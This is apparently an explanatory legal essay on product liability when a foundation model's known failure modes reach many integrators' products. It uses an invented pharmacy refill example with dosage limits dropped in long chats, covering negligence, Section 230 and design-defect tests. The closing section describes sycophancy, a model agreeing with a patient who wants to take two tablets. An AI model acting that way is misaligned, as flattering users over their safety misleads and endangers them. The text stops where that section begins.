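# Product liability for known defects in foundation models built into other firms' products

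## How one model reaches thousands of products, and what product liability is

Product liability law lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from its makers and sellers. Courts developed most of it in cases about cars, bottles, drugs and machines, each with a manufacturer whose name was on the finished product. Foundation models don't fit this pattern well, because the firm that makes the model is often not the firm that makes the finished product. A developer trains a general-purpose AI model on broad data and controls its versions. Thousands of other firms, called integrators (statutes often say "deployers"), then build the model into their own products. If the model has a failure mode, meaning a harmful behavior that recurs at a measurable rate, every one of those products can inherit it.

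The developer is often the first to learn of a failure mode in its model. A failure mode is a known defect if the developer has found it, heard of it from others, or would have found it with reasonable testing, and if a court could call it a defect. The developer can then pay for a fix (retraining, a filter, a return to an earlier version, or withdrawal) or leave the model as it is. The strength of the legal incentive to fix the defect depends on who in the supply chain can repair what, and on what an injured person has to prove. Most of the cases come from the United States, and European Union law differs on several of the most important points.

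### From developer to user

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a model as a mathematical function from inputs to outputs, made up of a vast array of numbers called weights. In traditional software, programmers specify the function by hand. A foundation model instead gets its weights from training, first on a data set containing much of the text on the internet, then through reinforcement learning and further training on narrower data. So there is usually no line of code that a programmer could delete to remove a failure mode.

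The finished model reaches integrators in one of two ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and the integrator's software sends text to the model and receives text back through a programming interface (API). With downloadable weights, the integrator runs its own copy on machines it chooses. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) maps the roles in AI supply chains. It gives OpenAI as an example of restricted API access, and EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI as examples of full release. It also identifies intermediaries that fine-tune, monitor or deploy models for other firms and never deal directly with the end user.

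Integrators add a good deal to the model. They write standing instructions that it receives before the user types anything, and they connect it to their own data, such as patient records or a product catalogue. Some fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples from their own field, and many filter its inputs and outputs.

This division of work determines who can repair a failure. If a pharmacy loads an outdated dosage table, it can correct the table. But if the model loses track of instructions in long conversations, the pharmacy can only work around the problem by repeating the instruction every few turns, capping the length of a conversation, or running a separate check on each answer. These workarounds may help a lot in one product, but they do nothing for other products built on the model. When the developer hosts the model, only the developer can change the weights, and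 one change can reach every integrator at once. When integrators download the weights, they can retrain their own copies, and the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

Switching to another model is a limited remedy. Hopkins and colleagues point out that applications built around one model's idiosyncrasies can be costly to move. They also argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that let firms in conventional supply chains isolate and correct a failure. There is often little documentation of which firms depend on which others, so an injured user may not know which model the product used.

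### The pharmacy example

In a hypothetical case, a foundation model is built into a pharmacy's refill assistant and many similar products from other integrators. In long conversations, the model's answers sometimes omit a dosage limit that was in the instructions or the patient's record. The figures below cover all integrators together for one year.

| Quantity | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Long conversations | 500 million |
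| Failures, at one per million conversations | 500 |
| Serious injuries, at one per 50 failures | 10 |
| Loss, at $5 million per injury | $50 million |
| Cost of a fix that removes the failure | $20 million |

The fix is worth having because it costs 4 cents per long conversation and prevents 10 cents of expected harm, for a net gain of $30 million a year.

An integrator with 1% of the traffic has 5 million long conversations and 5 failures a year, and on average one serious injury per decade. Its expected loss is $500,000 a year, so it would never pay $20 million for the fix. It probably wouldn't notice a pattern either. Only the developer is in a position to see all 500 failures as one problem, and if the weights are downloadable, even the developer may see few of them. But the developer gains less from the fix than society does, because it pays the whole $20 million and saves only the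 part of the $50 million that injured people, or the integrators they sue, would otherwise have recovered from it.

The numbers are made up, but the type of harm is plausible. In 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI, alleging that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

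### Negligence, strict liability and three kinds of defect

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation. Tort law applies to new technologies by default, before any legislature acts. Ramakrishnan expects it to be the main way the law governs foundation models while there is little regulation.

Negligence is the most general tort. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care, and thereby caused the harm. American courts long let people sue only a seller with whom they had a contract, so negligence was of little use against manufacturers. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces the change to *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case in which New York's highest court allowed a negligence claim against a car maker that had sold the car through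 a dealer. The patient in the pharmacy example would depend on that change to sue the developer for negligence, since she has a contract with the pharmacy at most.

Strict liability arrived with mass production in the mid-twentieth century. It makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care. Sharkey gives the reasons that persuaded courts: the manufacturer is better placed to test and to track problems, it can spread losses through insurance or prices, and an injured customer can rarely prove what went wrong in the factory. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose non-binding "Restatements" summarise the law, adopted the rule in 1965 in section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts. The test was whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

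Lawyers now divide defects into three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own blueprint. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass.
- A design defect is a danger in the blueprint itself, present in every copy, that a reasonable design would have avoided.
- A warning defect (or failure to warn) is a lack of adequate notice about a risk that the maker knew or should have known and that users would not see for themselves.

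Liability remains truly strict mainly for manufacturing defects. For design defects, most American courts weigh a product's risks against its usefulness, and for warnings they ask what was reasonable. The Third Restatement, of 1998, went further and required the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, though Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this requirement. Plaintiffs in design cases therefore gain less from "strict" liability than the name suggests, because the argument is much like one about negligence.

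### Why a model's failure modes are usually design matters

One failure per million conversations sounds like a manufacturing problem, the AI equivalent of one cracked bottle in a million. The resemblance is misleading. A cracked bottle differs physically from its neighbours on the shelf. The copy of the model that dropped the dosage limit has exactly the same weights as the copies that kept it, and a patient with a similar conversation and some bad luck could have got the same answer from any of them. The tendency to fail is in the blueprint. (A corrupted download, or a server running a damaged copy, would be a real manufacturing defect, but that is a different and much rarer kind of trouble.)

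Ramakrishnan agrees that even egregious flaws in a model are probably not manufacturing defects. He sees this as a problem for plaintiffs, who then have to prove what the developer did wrong inside a process that outsiders can't see. He proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" within negligence. Under it, a plaintiff could get to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance.

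Mark Geistfeld of New York University, who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, reads the existing rules differently. In an article that The ALI Adviser summarised in July 2026, he notes that the Third Restatement defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended. An airbag maker intends the bag to inflate when certain sensors trip, whereas AI developers tend to state the safe outcome as the goal, as in "filter harmful content". Every failure of such a safeguard then departs from the developer's intention and triggers strict liability, however careful the design. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" and thinks it would punish firms for adding safeguards. He would return to the consumer-expectations test, under which an adequate warning lowers what consumers expect.

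If courts followed the Third Restatement's wording to that conclusion, all ten injured patients in the pharmacy example could recover without debating alternative designs, provided the developer had coded dosage limits as something to preserve. Courts could do this, but Geistfeld presents the result as a reason to change the rule. So far, plaintiffs in chatbot cases have based their claims on design features, and a design defect is the better working assumption.

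### Product or service

Before a judge considers whether a model is defective, its developer can argue in three ways that product liability does not apply. One is that a model is not a product. Courts have traditionally not applied strict liability to services, such as the work of doctors, accountants and architects, and they have hesitated to apply it to anything intangible, including software. A model offered through an API is intangible, and the customer pays for continuing access. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated California suits.

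Sharkey answers that the old exception protected individual human judgment, and that courts should instead consider whether something exposes society to grave and widespread harm, as a model in thousands of products can. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles the question there by counting software as a product. American trial courts are split. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida federal court treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about specific design features. A California court in *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023) found Facebook "more akin to a service", while the federal judge in the social media addiction litigation declined to classify whole platforms and assessed their features individually.

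Plaintiffs who lose this argument can still sue for negligence, which doesn't require a product. A California state court held that social media platforms are not products but let negligence claims over them proceed. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes the case as a precedent for thousands of similar suits. The judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Negligence may also apply more broadly than product liability in some situations. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release and a developer's internal use of its own model among the situations where product liability is limited in scope.

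### Protected speech

A model's output is mostly words, and the First Amendment restricts liability for words. Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that its users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. The judge let the company raise its users' rights but was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output is protected speech. Developers can also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court recognised that the First Amendment protects some of the choices platforms make in curating content.

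Plaintiffs reply that they are challenging a product's design. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* recounts that the judge who upheld the addiction verdict accepted this distinction between liability for content and liability for product design. The distinction is harder to apply to a model than to an endless feed or an autoplay button. The pharmacy patient is harmed by reading a sentence and believing it, so the developer can argue that she is really suing over the sentence. Her best response is probably that the model failed to carry a number from one part of a conversation to another, as it was supposed to, and that this failure has nothing to do with any opinion or message.

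### Platform immunity

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". This is why a person defamed on Facebook sues whoever wrote the post and not Meta. Whether Section 230 covers a model depends on who provides the output. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the section as a congressman, agrees with the view that the chatbot itself is the content provider. On that view, the section does not protect the company behind the chatbot.

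The argument for immunity is that a model only remixes what other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this should fail whenever the false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. It also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that humans, too, speak by rearranging words they have met, and this does not excuse them from libel. Developers have a more promising argument when users provoke the harmful output. Reason quotes the legal scholar Jess Miers, who finds it hard to justify liability where a company had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them. Neither argument helps the developer much in the pharmacy example, because the patient did not trick the model and the source material contained the limit that the answer left out.

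Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects chatbots. The best-known ruling, *Garcia*, did not address the section, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* notes. Some press accounts, including Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026), therefore go too far in stating that courts have already rejected that defense. The nearest decisions involve platforms that apply AI tools to other people's material. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) contrasts rulings from one federal court in California. In *Ryan v. X*, the court left immunity in place for a site that used AI to moderate posts. In *Forrest v. Meta* and *Bouck v. Meta*, it treated as a question of fact whether Meta's AI tools had contributed enough to advertisements for Meta to lose immunity. In August 2026 the firm still described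 generative features as an issue of first impression.

Court procedure has moved in plaintiffs' favour. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *California v. Meta* that a company refused Section 230 immunity can't appeal that refusal immediately. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services will have to fight long and costly suits before they can win dismissal. The ruling matters particularly for known defects, because a suit that continues gets to discovery, where plaintiffs can demand internal test results and incident reports.

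New York's highest court came close to the underlying question in November 2026, when it dismissed every claim in suits by victims of the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo, who blamed social media companies for radicalising the gunman. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, counts the vote as three, one and three. The court dismissed the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan under Section 230. For Meta, Google, YouTube and Reddit, the majority relied on causation, reasoning that the gunman's decision to kill was too extraordinary to trace back to the design of a platform. A footnote limits that reasoning to cases where the allegedly defective features harmed the shooter and not the plaintiffs directly. Judge Halligan, who cast the deciding vote, agreed with the three dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged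 a wrongful design. In the pharmacy example, no crime comes between the design and the injury, since the patient reads the refill message and takes the dose.

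## What counts as knowing about a defect

If the pharmacy patient gets past these threshold defences, her lawyers will ask what the developer knew about missing dosage limits and how long it had known. The developer has actual knowledge of what its staff found or heard from others, and constructive knowledge of what reasonable testing would have shown them. Courts treat the two alike for many purposes.

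Courts mostly care whether a developer knew about the kind of failure, rather than a particular case of it. A developer can know that models lose track of instructions in long conversations without having heard of a single patient who missed a dosage limit. It can also know of one such patient and wrongly blame the pharmacy's instructions. If a maker knows that its product will injure some users, it doesn't need to know which ones to count as knowing about the defect.

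### What a drug maker should have known

Much of the American law on what counts as knowing about a defect comes from drug cases. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the plaintiff had grey teeth because her father, a doctor, had treated her childhood infections with a tetracycline antibiotic. He said it was Lederle's Declomycin, which he gave her from 1960 to the end of 1963. Lederle first warned about tooth staining in mid-December 1963, and argued that nobody had known about it earlier. The court held that drug makers must warn of dangers they know of, or should know of from "reasonably obtainable or available knowledge". It reversed a judgment for Lederle and sent the case back.

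Courts expect a manufacturer to know what an expert in its field would know. The duty to warn also covers defects that the manufacturer learns of after distribution, according to a case summary from the law firm McCarter & English (2019). Casebriefs' *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corporation*, a digest of a case about silicone breast implants, describes a similar rule in Massachusetts, where a manufacturer is not liable for failing to warn of a risk that reasonable testing before the sale could not have revealed.

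### Four ways a developer might find out

If the developer in the pharmacy example measures the failure before release and correctly finds that it occurs once per million long conversations, the developer has actual knowledge of the failure mode and its rate, and a court would require no more knowledge than that.

The case is harder if the developer measured nothing, because someone has to work out what reasonable testing would have shown. If one long conversation in a million fails, a tester needs about 3 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. That is a lot to run before release, though software can generate and check the conversations, and tests aimed at long patient records might find the problem sooner. After release, users produce 3 million long conversations in a little over two days. If the developer hosts the model and its contracts let it examine the traffic, its failure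 to notice the defect may be hard to excuse after a month, even if not knowing was reasonable at release.

A complaint from an integrator gives the developer actual knowledge of one failure. Eight doctors complained to Lederle in 1963 that Declomycin was staining teeth, and the company raised the matter with the Food and Drug Administration that May. One complaint from one pharmacy is weaker evidence, since the fault could lie in the pharmacy's own data. But the developer can try to reproduce the failure, and if it doesn't, a court could reasonably treat it as knowing what the attempt would have shown. The same applies to complaints that sit in separate customer files because nobody adds them up, which was part of the problem with General Motors' ignition switches.

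Reports from outside researchers often lead to arguments about relevance. Both sides' experts in *Feldman* agreed that by 1960 the scientific literature linked tetracyclines to tooth staining. One 1959 article reported dark staining in 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses. The plaintiff's expert thought Lederle should have started investigating in 1956, when a study of mice appeared. Lederle's expert replied that massive doses in very sick children proved little about normal use. An AI developer can raise a similar objection when a researcher triggers a failure with strange, enormously long prompts. The objection may be fair if the report is offered as proof of a defect, but it is a poor reason not to run a more realistic test.

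When all current models share a weakness, their developers are in a position similar to that of Lederle, which made tetracyclines. In November 1962 Lederle proposed a staining warning for all its tetracyclines. The FDA agreed for the others but excluded Declomycin, citing "practically no specific clinical evidence" about that drug. The trial judge nevertheless told the jury that relying on the FDA would not excuse Lederle if it knew or should have known that a warning was necessary. Developers likewise can't plausibly deny knowing that models sometimes lose track of instructions. That knowledge is probably enough to require them to give integrators a general warning and do some testing of their own models. But they can infer little from it about how often a particular model loses track of a dosage limit, or whether anyone knows how to prevent this.

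### The evidence developers create

Developers write much of the evidence of what they knew. Many publish a system card with each major model, which reports the tests they ran and the failures they found. A failure rate in a system card is close to conclusive proof of actual knowledge from the day of publication, and earlier drafts and test results may show that the developer knew sooner. Published results can also help the defence. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI answered that its GPT-4o model had passed thorough testing, including on users' mental health, and pointed to its published safety scorecard, as Ramakrishnan notes.

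On 26 August 2025, the day the estate sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which says that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

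The statement shows that OpenAI had actual knowledge of this kind of failure by that date at the latest. OpenAI also wrote that it had "learned over time" about the problem, so plaintiffs injured earlier will want to find out when it began to learn of it. The statement does not give a failure rate or identify any particular user.

Suppose the developer in the pharmacy example had published the same words. The developer would say that it was describing safeguards against self-harm, and that a missing number is a different problem. The patient would say that in both cases the model's instructions had less effect as the conversation grew longer. I expect that whether the words help the patient would depend largely on how broadly the judge describes the failure mode. A broad description makes knowledge easy to prove, but makes it harder for the patient to name a specific fix that the developer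 should have used.

A developer's improvements can also be evidence that it knew about a defect. In a later post, OpenAI described moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so it had evidently compared how safely its models handled them. In a 2026 follow-up, OpenAI reported tests in which the model received summaries of earlier safety-relevant context. On GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the summaries. OpenAI can present this work as diligence, but a plaintiff can present it as proof that the company could measure the problem and reduce it with little loss of quality.

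A company's internal messages are often more damaging than anything it publishes. Several complaints that Ramakrishnan cites allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google by a day, compressed months of safety evaluation into a week, and overruled staff who wanted more time to test the model for failures. OpenAI says its testing was thorough. If messages confirmed the allegations, they would show that the company knew it hadn't tested the model properly, which is different from knowing about a particular failure.

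### What knowledge changes

Constructive knowledge is usually enough for ordinary claims, including failure to warn. In negligence, knowledge makes the harm foreseeable, and a jury can then consider whether a careful developer would have paid to fix the defect.

Actual knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter. The Second Restatement reserves them for outrageous conduct, including "reckless indifference to the rights of others". Ramakrishnan also cites a leading treatise that describes the modern standard as conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk. A memo recording ten expected serious injuries a year, a $20 million fix and a decision to do nothing would greatly help the pharmacy patient's lawyers. The developer could answer that one serious injury per 50 million conversations is not a substantial risk, but a jury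 would probably pay more attention to the ten people injured each year.

### The argument that liability rewards not looking

If knowledge is this expensive, a developer might prefer not to have it. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, made the argument about chemicals, and Ramakrishnan applies a version of it to AI. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An injured person has to prove that the product caused the harm.
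2. Much of the necessary evidence comes from safety research that nobody except the manufacturer is likely to do.
3. A manufacturer that does no research will therefore usually escape liability.
4. A manufacturer that does the research and finds a danger has produced evidence for plaintiffs, and may face punitive damages.
5. Good research earns no dependable protection in return.
6. So a manufacturer that cares only about its own costs will choose not to look.

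Wagner supports the fifth premise by pointing out that only some states protect manufacturers whose research was state of the art, and that plaintiffs usually choose where to sue. If a jury finds the research slightly inadequate, the manufacturer loses the protection and the plaintiff can still use the results. To support the conclusion, Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce, and partly blames the liability rules. Margaret Berger argued in the same year that the burden of proving causation encourages companies to test and disclose too little. In *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts*, Pierce rejects both scholars' remedies but accepts that liability deters testing, adding that nobody can know by how much.

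The argument is weaker for the pharmacy example than for a chemical that causes cancer decades later. Wagner limits it to such delayed harms because causation is much easier to prove when an injury follows quickly. The patient may have the refill message on her phone. Outsiders can also test a model through its API, and developers have to test their models to improve them. An AI developer therefore can't really remain completely ignorant, but it can avoid measuring particular failures or writing down what it finds. The patient still needs the developer's records to show that her case was one of 500 and that a fix existed.

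Ramakrishnan thinks the problem could be worse in AI because AI developers face much less regulatory pressure to test and disclose than makers of many other dangerous products do. Society also depends on those developers for most of its understanding of the risks.

A developer can have a financial incentive not to look for defects if its records would help injured patients recover damages. Suppose, for illustration, that patients recover 30% of their losses if the developer never looked, and 60% if it looked and kept records. Not looking then costs the developer $15 million a year. Looking and doing nothing costs $30 million plus any punitive damages, and looking and fixing costs $20 million plus the testing, so the developer does best by not looking. If patients could recover 50% without the records, not looking would cost $25 million, and looking and fixing would be cheaper as long as the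 tests cost less than $5 million. The added liability for knowing about a defect therefore matters most for failures that the developer wouldn't find worth fixing or wouldn't know how to fix. Testing can also increase liability for past injuries, because the results help patients who were already injured to sue, while a fix protects only future patients.

### Making ignorance less attractive

A developer gains little from not looking for defects if courts apply constructive knowledge, which means treating it as knowing whatever a reasonable search would have found. But a plaintiff generally can't win just by showing that the developer failed to test. Bexis, who writes a blog for defence lawyers in drug and device cases, quotes a Pennsylvania appeals court's ruling that failure to test is not an independent claim and belongs within claims about design or warnings. The plaintiff then has to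 show what the missing test would have revealed.

Showing what testing would have revealed is easier with a model than with a chemical. Wagner cites an estimate of six to eight years for a government study of one chemical. If the developer has kept the old version of a model, an expert with access to it could run 3 million conversations far faster. Constructive knowledge should therefore work better against AI developers than it did against chemical companies. It does less to close the gap in punitive damages, unless the plaintiff can show that the developer avoided testing because it suspected what it would find.

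Testing also has some value as a defence. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer answered a complaint about dangerous model behavior by calling the behavior impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and it's hard to make that claim without tests. But the tests have to cover the conditions in which the model fails, so a good score on short exchanges would do little for a developer whose model fails in long ones.

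Strict liability could weaken a developer's incentive to avoid learning about defects, because it would have to pay for injuries whatever it knew. But Ramakrishnan gives two reasons a developer might still prefer not to know. Juries would still award more for pain and suffering, and sometimes punitive damages, against a developer that knew. Evidence that the model caused an injury would also become more dangerous to the developer, because careful conduct would no longer be a defence. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to release its weights. Victims of a cyberattack may struggle to prove which downloaded model the attacker used, whereas an API can keep logs. Negligence law discourages a developer from choosing the riskier release without good reason, because doing so would make it more likely to lose in court, but strict liability would remove that deterrent.

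The second objection is weaker for the pharmacy's hosted model, because a saved message can show what the patient read. Strict liability would probably encourage more investigation there, but it would also give the developer a reason to keep fewer logs.

Ramakrishnan favours mandatory investigation, with independent parties checking the work. He also suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages when a developer harmed someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. Developers would then be penalised for ignorance rather than for knowledge. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, similarly wants liability rules that make companies investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning.

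It is hard to decide how much testing is enough. Wagner's 1997 proposal would have let plaintiffs make an initial case by showing inadequate testing, exposure to the product and a serious harm that the product might have caused. Pierce objects that courts are bad at judging whether testing was adequate. At the time, the cheapest useful toxicity test cost under $10,000, while bringing a new drug through FDA approval cost an estimated $231 million, including research and development. Pierce imagines a cancer patient suing the sellers of his morning coffee and orange juice, both of which contain known animal carcinogens. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by specifying the test in advance, for instance a set number of long conversations in which a dosage limit appears near the beginning.

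Existing statutes are narrower than that. California's S.B. 53 requires large AI companies to report risks and safeguards, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that it limits financial penalties and doesn't focus on liability for harm. It also targets catastrophic risks, which don't include a missing dosage limit. The EU's AI Act requires some incident reporting, but its limits could leave serious incidents unreported, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

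Testing rules won't help much if no one keeps the results. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, warn that cyber insurers may avoid collecting detailed incident data because plaintiffs could obtain it and use it against policyholders. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, propose systematic safety documentation for frontier developers, drawing on practice in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation software. A documentation duty would be stronger with an adverse inference, which lets a court assume that missing records would have helped the plaintiff. The EU's new Product Liability Directive has a related rule, under which a court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after being ordered to.

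A dated failure report from outside researchers also gives a developer actual knowledge of the report's contents, whether or not it wanted to know. Ramakrishnan observes that many independent testers now depend on developers' voluntary cooperation for access, and so have reason not to upset them. A protected reporting channel would stop developers from suing researchers or cutting off their access for good-faith testing. It could also pass a report to other developers whose models share the weakness, and to the integrators that use those models. A developer that prefers ignorance has no reason to set up such a channel, so legislators would probably have to require it.

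## When leaving a failure mode in place is a design defect

Knowing about a failure mode doesn't by itself make a developer liable for it. Car makers know that people will die in every model they sell, but courts don't treat every car as defective. The pharmacy patient also has to show that the design was unacceptable. American courts use two main tests for this, which differ most on whether she has to propose a better design.

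### Risk-utility and consumer expectations

Under the risk-utility test, a jury weighs the danger in a design against the drawbacks of removing it. Section 2(b) of the Third Restatement sets out the strictest version, under which a product is defective in design if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving out that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff has to identify the alternative, but nobody needs to have sold it if an expert can persuade the jury that it was practical. The jury also considers what buyers would lose through higher prices, worse performance or less choice.

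The consumer-expectations test comes from section 402A of the Second Restatement. A product fails the test if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, given what people generally know about such products. The plaintiff doesn't have to propose an alternative design.

California, where the largest group of suits against OpenAI is pending, accepts either test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), falling lumber had injured the operator of a high-lift loader on sloping ground, and he argued that the machine should have had stabilising outriggers and a roll bar. The state's Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can win in two ways:

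- The plaintiff proves that the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
- The plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury, and the maker then fails to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks.

The second route greatly helps people suing AI developers, because the developer has most of the evidence about costs and alternatives and would lose if that evidence were inconclusive. *Barker* also allows the jury to judge the design in hindsight.

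The same court later narrowed the consumer-expectations test. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a collision pushed a car's front wheel into the floor and broke the driver's ankles. The court thought that ordinary drivers have no clear idea how a wheel assembly should behave in such a crash, so juries in such technical cases must weigh risks and benefits instead.

The pharmacy patient has a good argument under either test. Anyone can understand that a refill message should include the dosage limit. The developer would cite *Soule* and argue that only experts know how well a model can keep track of a long conversation. She could reply that her expectation was about the message, not how the model worked. The family of Adam Raine also relies on consumer expectations in its suit against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

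Under the risk-utility test, the patient can cite a $20 million fix that prevents $50 million of harm a year. The comparison has to cover all 500 million long conversations because the fix applies to all of them. A developer that compared the $20 million with her $5 million injury alone would be counting the full cost of the fix while leaving out its benefit to everyone else.

Given the $30 million gap, the fix would still be worth having if it made each long conversation up to 6 cents less useful, or if it caused up to six new serious injuries a year (but not both). If the side effects were worse than that, the developer could reasonably leave the failure in place. The developer might still have trouble with a jury, because jurors can react badly to a company that has put a price on injuries, as Ford found with the Pinto.

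### What an alternative design is for a model

A developer can't edit a model's weights as precisely as an engineer can add a missing roll bar to a loader's design, but it has several other ways to change what reaches the patient. It can go back to an earlier version, add a filter that checks each answer against the patient's record, make the model refuse to discuss doses in long conversations, or retrain it.

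The table gives invented annual figures for each option in the pharmacy example, with retraining as the $20 million fix. The third column includes both lost usefulness and new injuries.

| Alternative design | Direct cost | Side effects | Harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | $1 million | $40 million | $50 million | $9 million |
| Added filter | $5 million | $10 million | $30 million | $15 million |
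| Refusal rule | $1 million | $30 million | $50 million | $19 million |
| Retraining | $20 million | none | $50 million | $30 million |

An earlier version is the easiest alternative to prove, because it exists and the developer once thought it good enough to sell. But reverting to it undoes every improvement made since. The $40 million in the table is based on the assumption that pharmacies and patients lose $25 million of usefulness and that the old model's other mistakes cause three more serious injuries. The commentary to section 2(b) rules out an alternative that would have protected this plaintiff but introduced equal or greater dangers for others. If the old model's other mistakes injured ten more people instead of three, the developer would have a complete answer to the argument that it should have reverted.

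The filter is cheap but misses 40% of the failures. It also wrongly stops one long conversation in a thousand, or 500,000 a year, and each costs $20 of a pharmacist's time. The refusal rule catches every failure but sends 10 million patients a year to the telephone, at $3 a call. A rule like this is easy to write and looks safe, but much of the burden falls on people who would have received a correct answer.

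All four options are better than doing nothing, and the patient needs only one of them to show a design defect. Even if the developer has installed the filter, a patient whose bad message got past it could still argue that the developer should have chosen retraining instead, because retraining would cost $5 million more in total and prevent the remaining $20 million of harm.

Retraining usually has side effects. A change that makes a model keep following early instructions might also make it keep using a dose that the doctor has since changed. The developer can measure this by running both versions on the same conversations, which is much easier than crash-testing two car designs. If the developer has never made the comparison, a California jury could count that against it, because *Barker* requires the developer to prove that the existing design's benefits outweighed its risks.

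Developers often release new versions, so an improved model will usually exist by the time of trial. In federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents the patient from using the improvement to prove a defect, though she can use it to prove that a fix was feasible if the developer disputes that. Since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California state courts have let plaintiffs in strict liability cases use later improvements as evidence of a defect. The federal rule is meant to keep companies from delaying repairs for fear of creating evidence, but the California court doubted that a mass manufacturer would risk many more injuries to avoid creating it.

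Courts normally judge a design as of the day the maker sold the product. But a hosted model generates each answer on the developer's servers, so a patient injured in December can argue that the court should judge the design as of December, and that the developer should have acted on what it knew by then. If the model's weights were downloaded, the developer can argue more strongly for the download date.

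### Whether a rival's lower failure rate proves feasibility

Suppose a competitor's model drops a dosage limit once per 50 million long conversations, while the developer's model drops it once per million. The patient might also point to the competitor's model, because how a design compares with others in actual use is relevant under the Third Restatement.

A much lower failure rate in a rival's model would show that such a rate was technically possible. It wouldn't show what reaching that rate would have cost the developer, which can't copy the rival's weights and may not know its training methods. It would prove little about a model sold a year earlier. The patient would also have to show that the two rates come from similar conversations.

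Comparing two models from the same developer avoids some of these problems. If the safer model in this invented case came from the same developer, the developer could hardly claim ignorance of its own training methods. But it could answer that the pharmacy's model is its faster and cheaper one, and that buyers wanted speed at a low price. Courts have accepted similar arguments about vehicles. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), a federal appeals court held that a Volkswagen van, which had very little structure in front of the driver, should be compared with other vans, not ordinary passenger cars. The plaintiff's best comparison is therefore with a model of similar size, price and date, and if such a model is much safer, the developer needs a good explanation.

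A developer doesn't escape liability just because all its rivals' models have the same failure mode. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that an entire industry can be careless.

### A failure with a ready fix: sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users when it shouldn't. In a pharmacy, a sycophantic model might agree with a patient who has decided that two tablets would work better than one.

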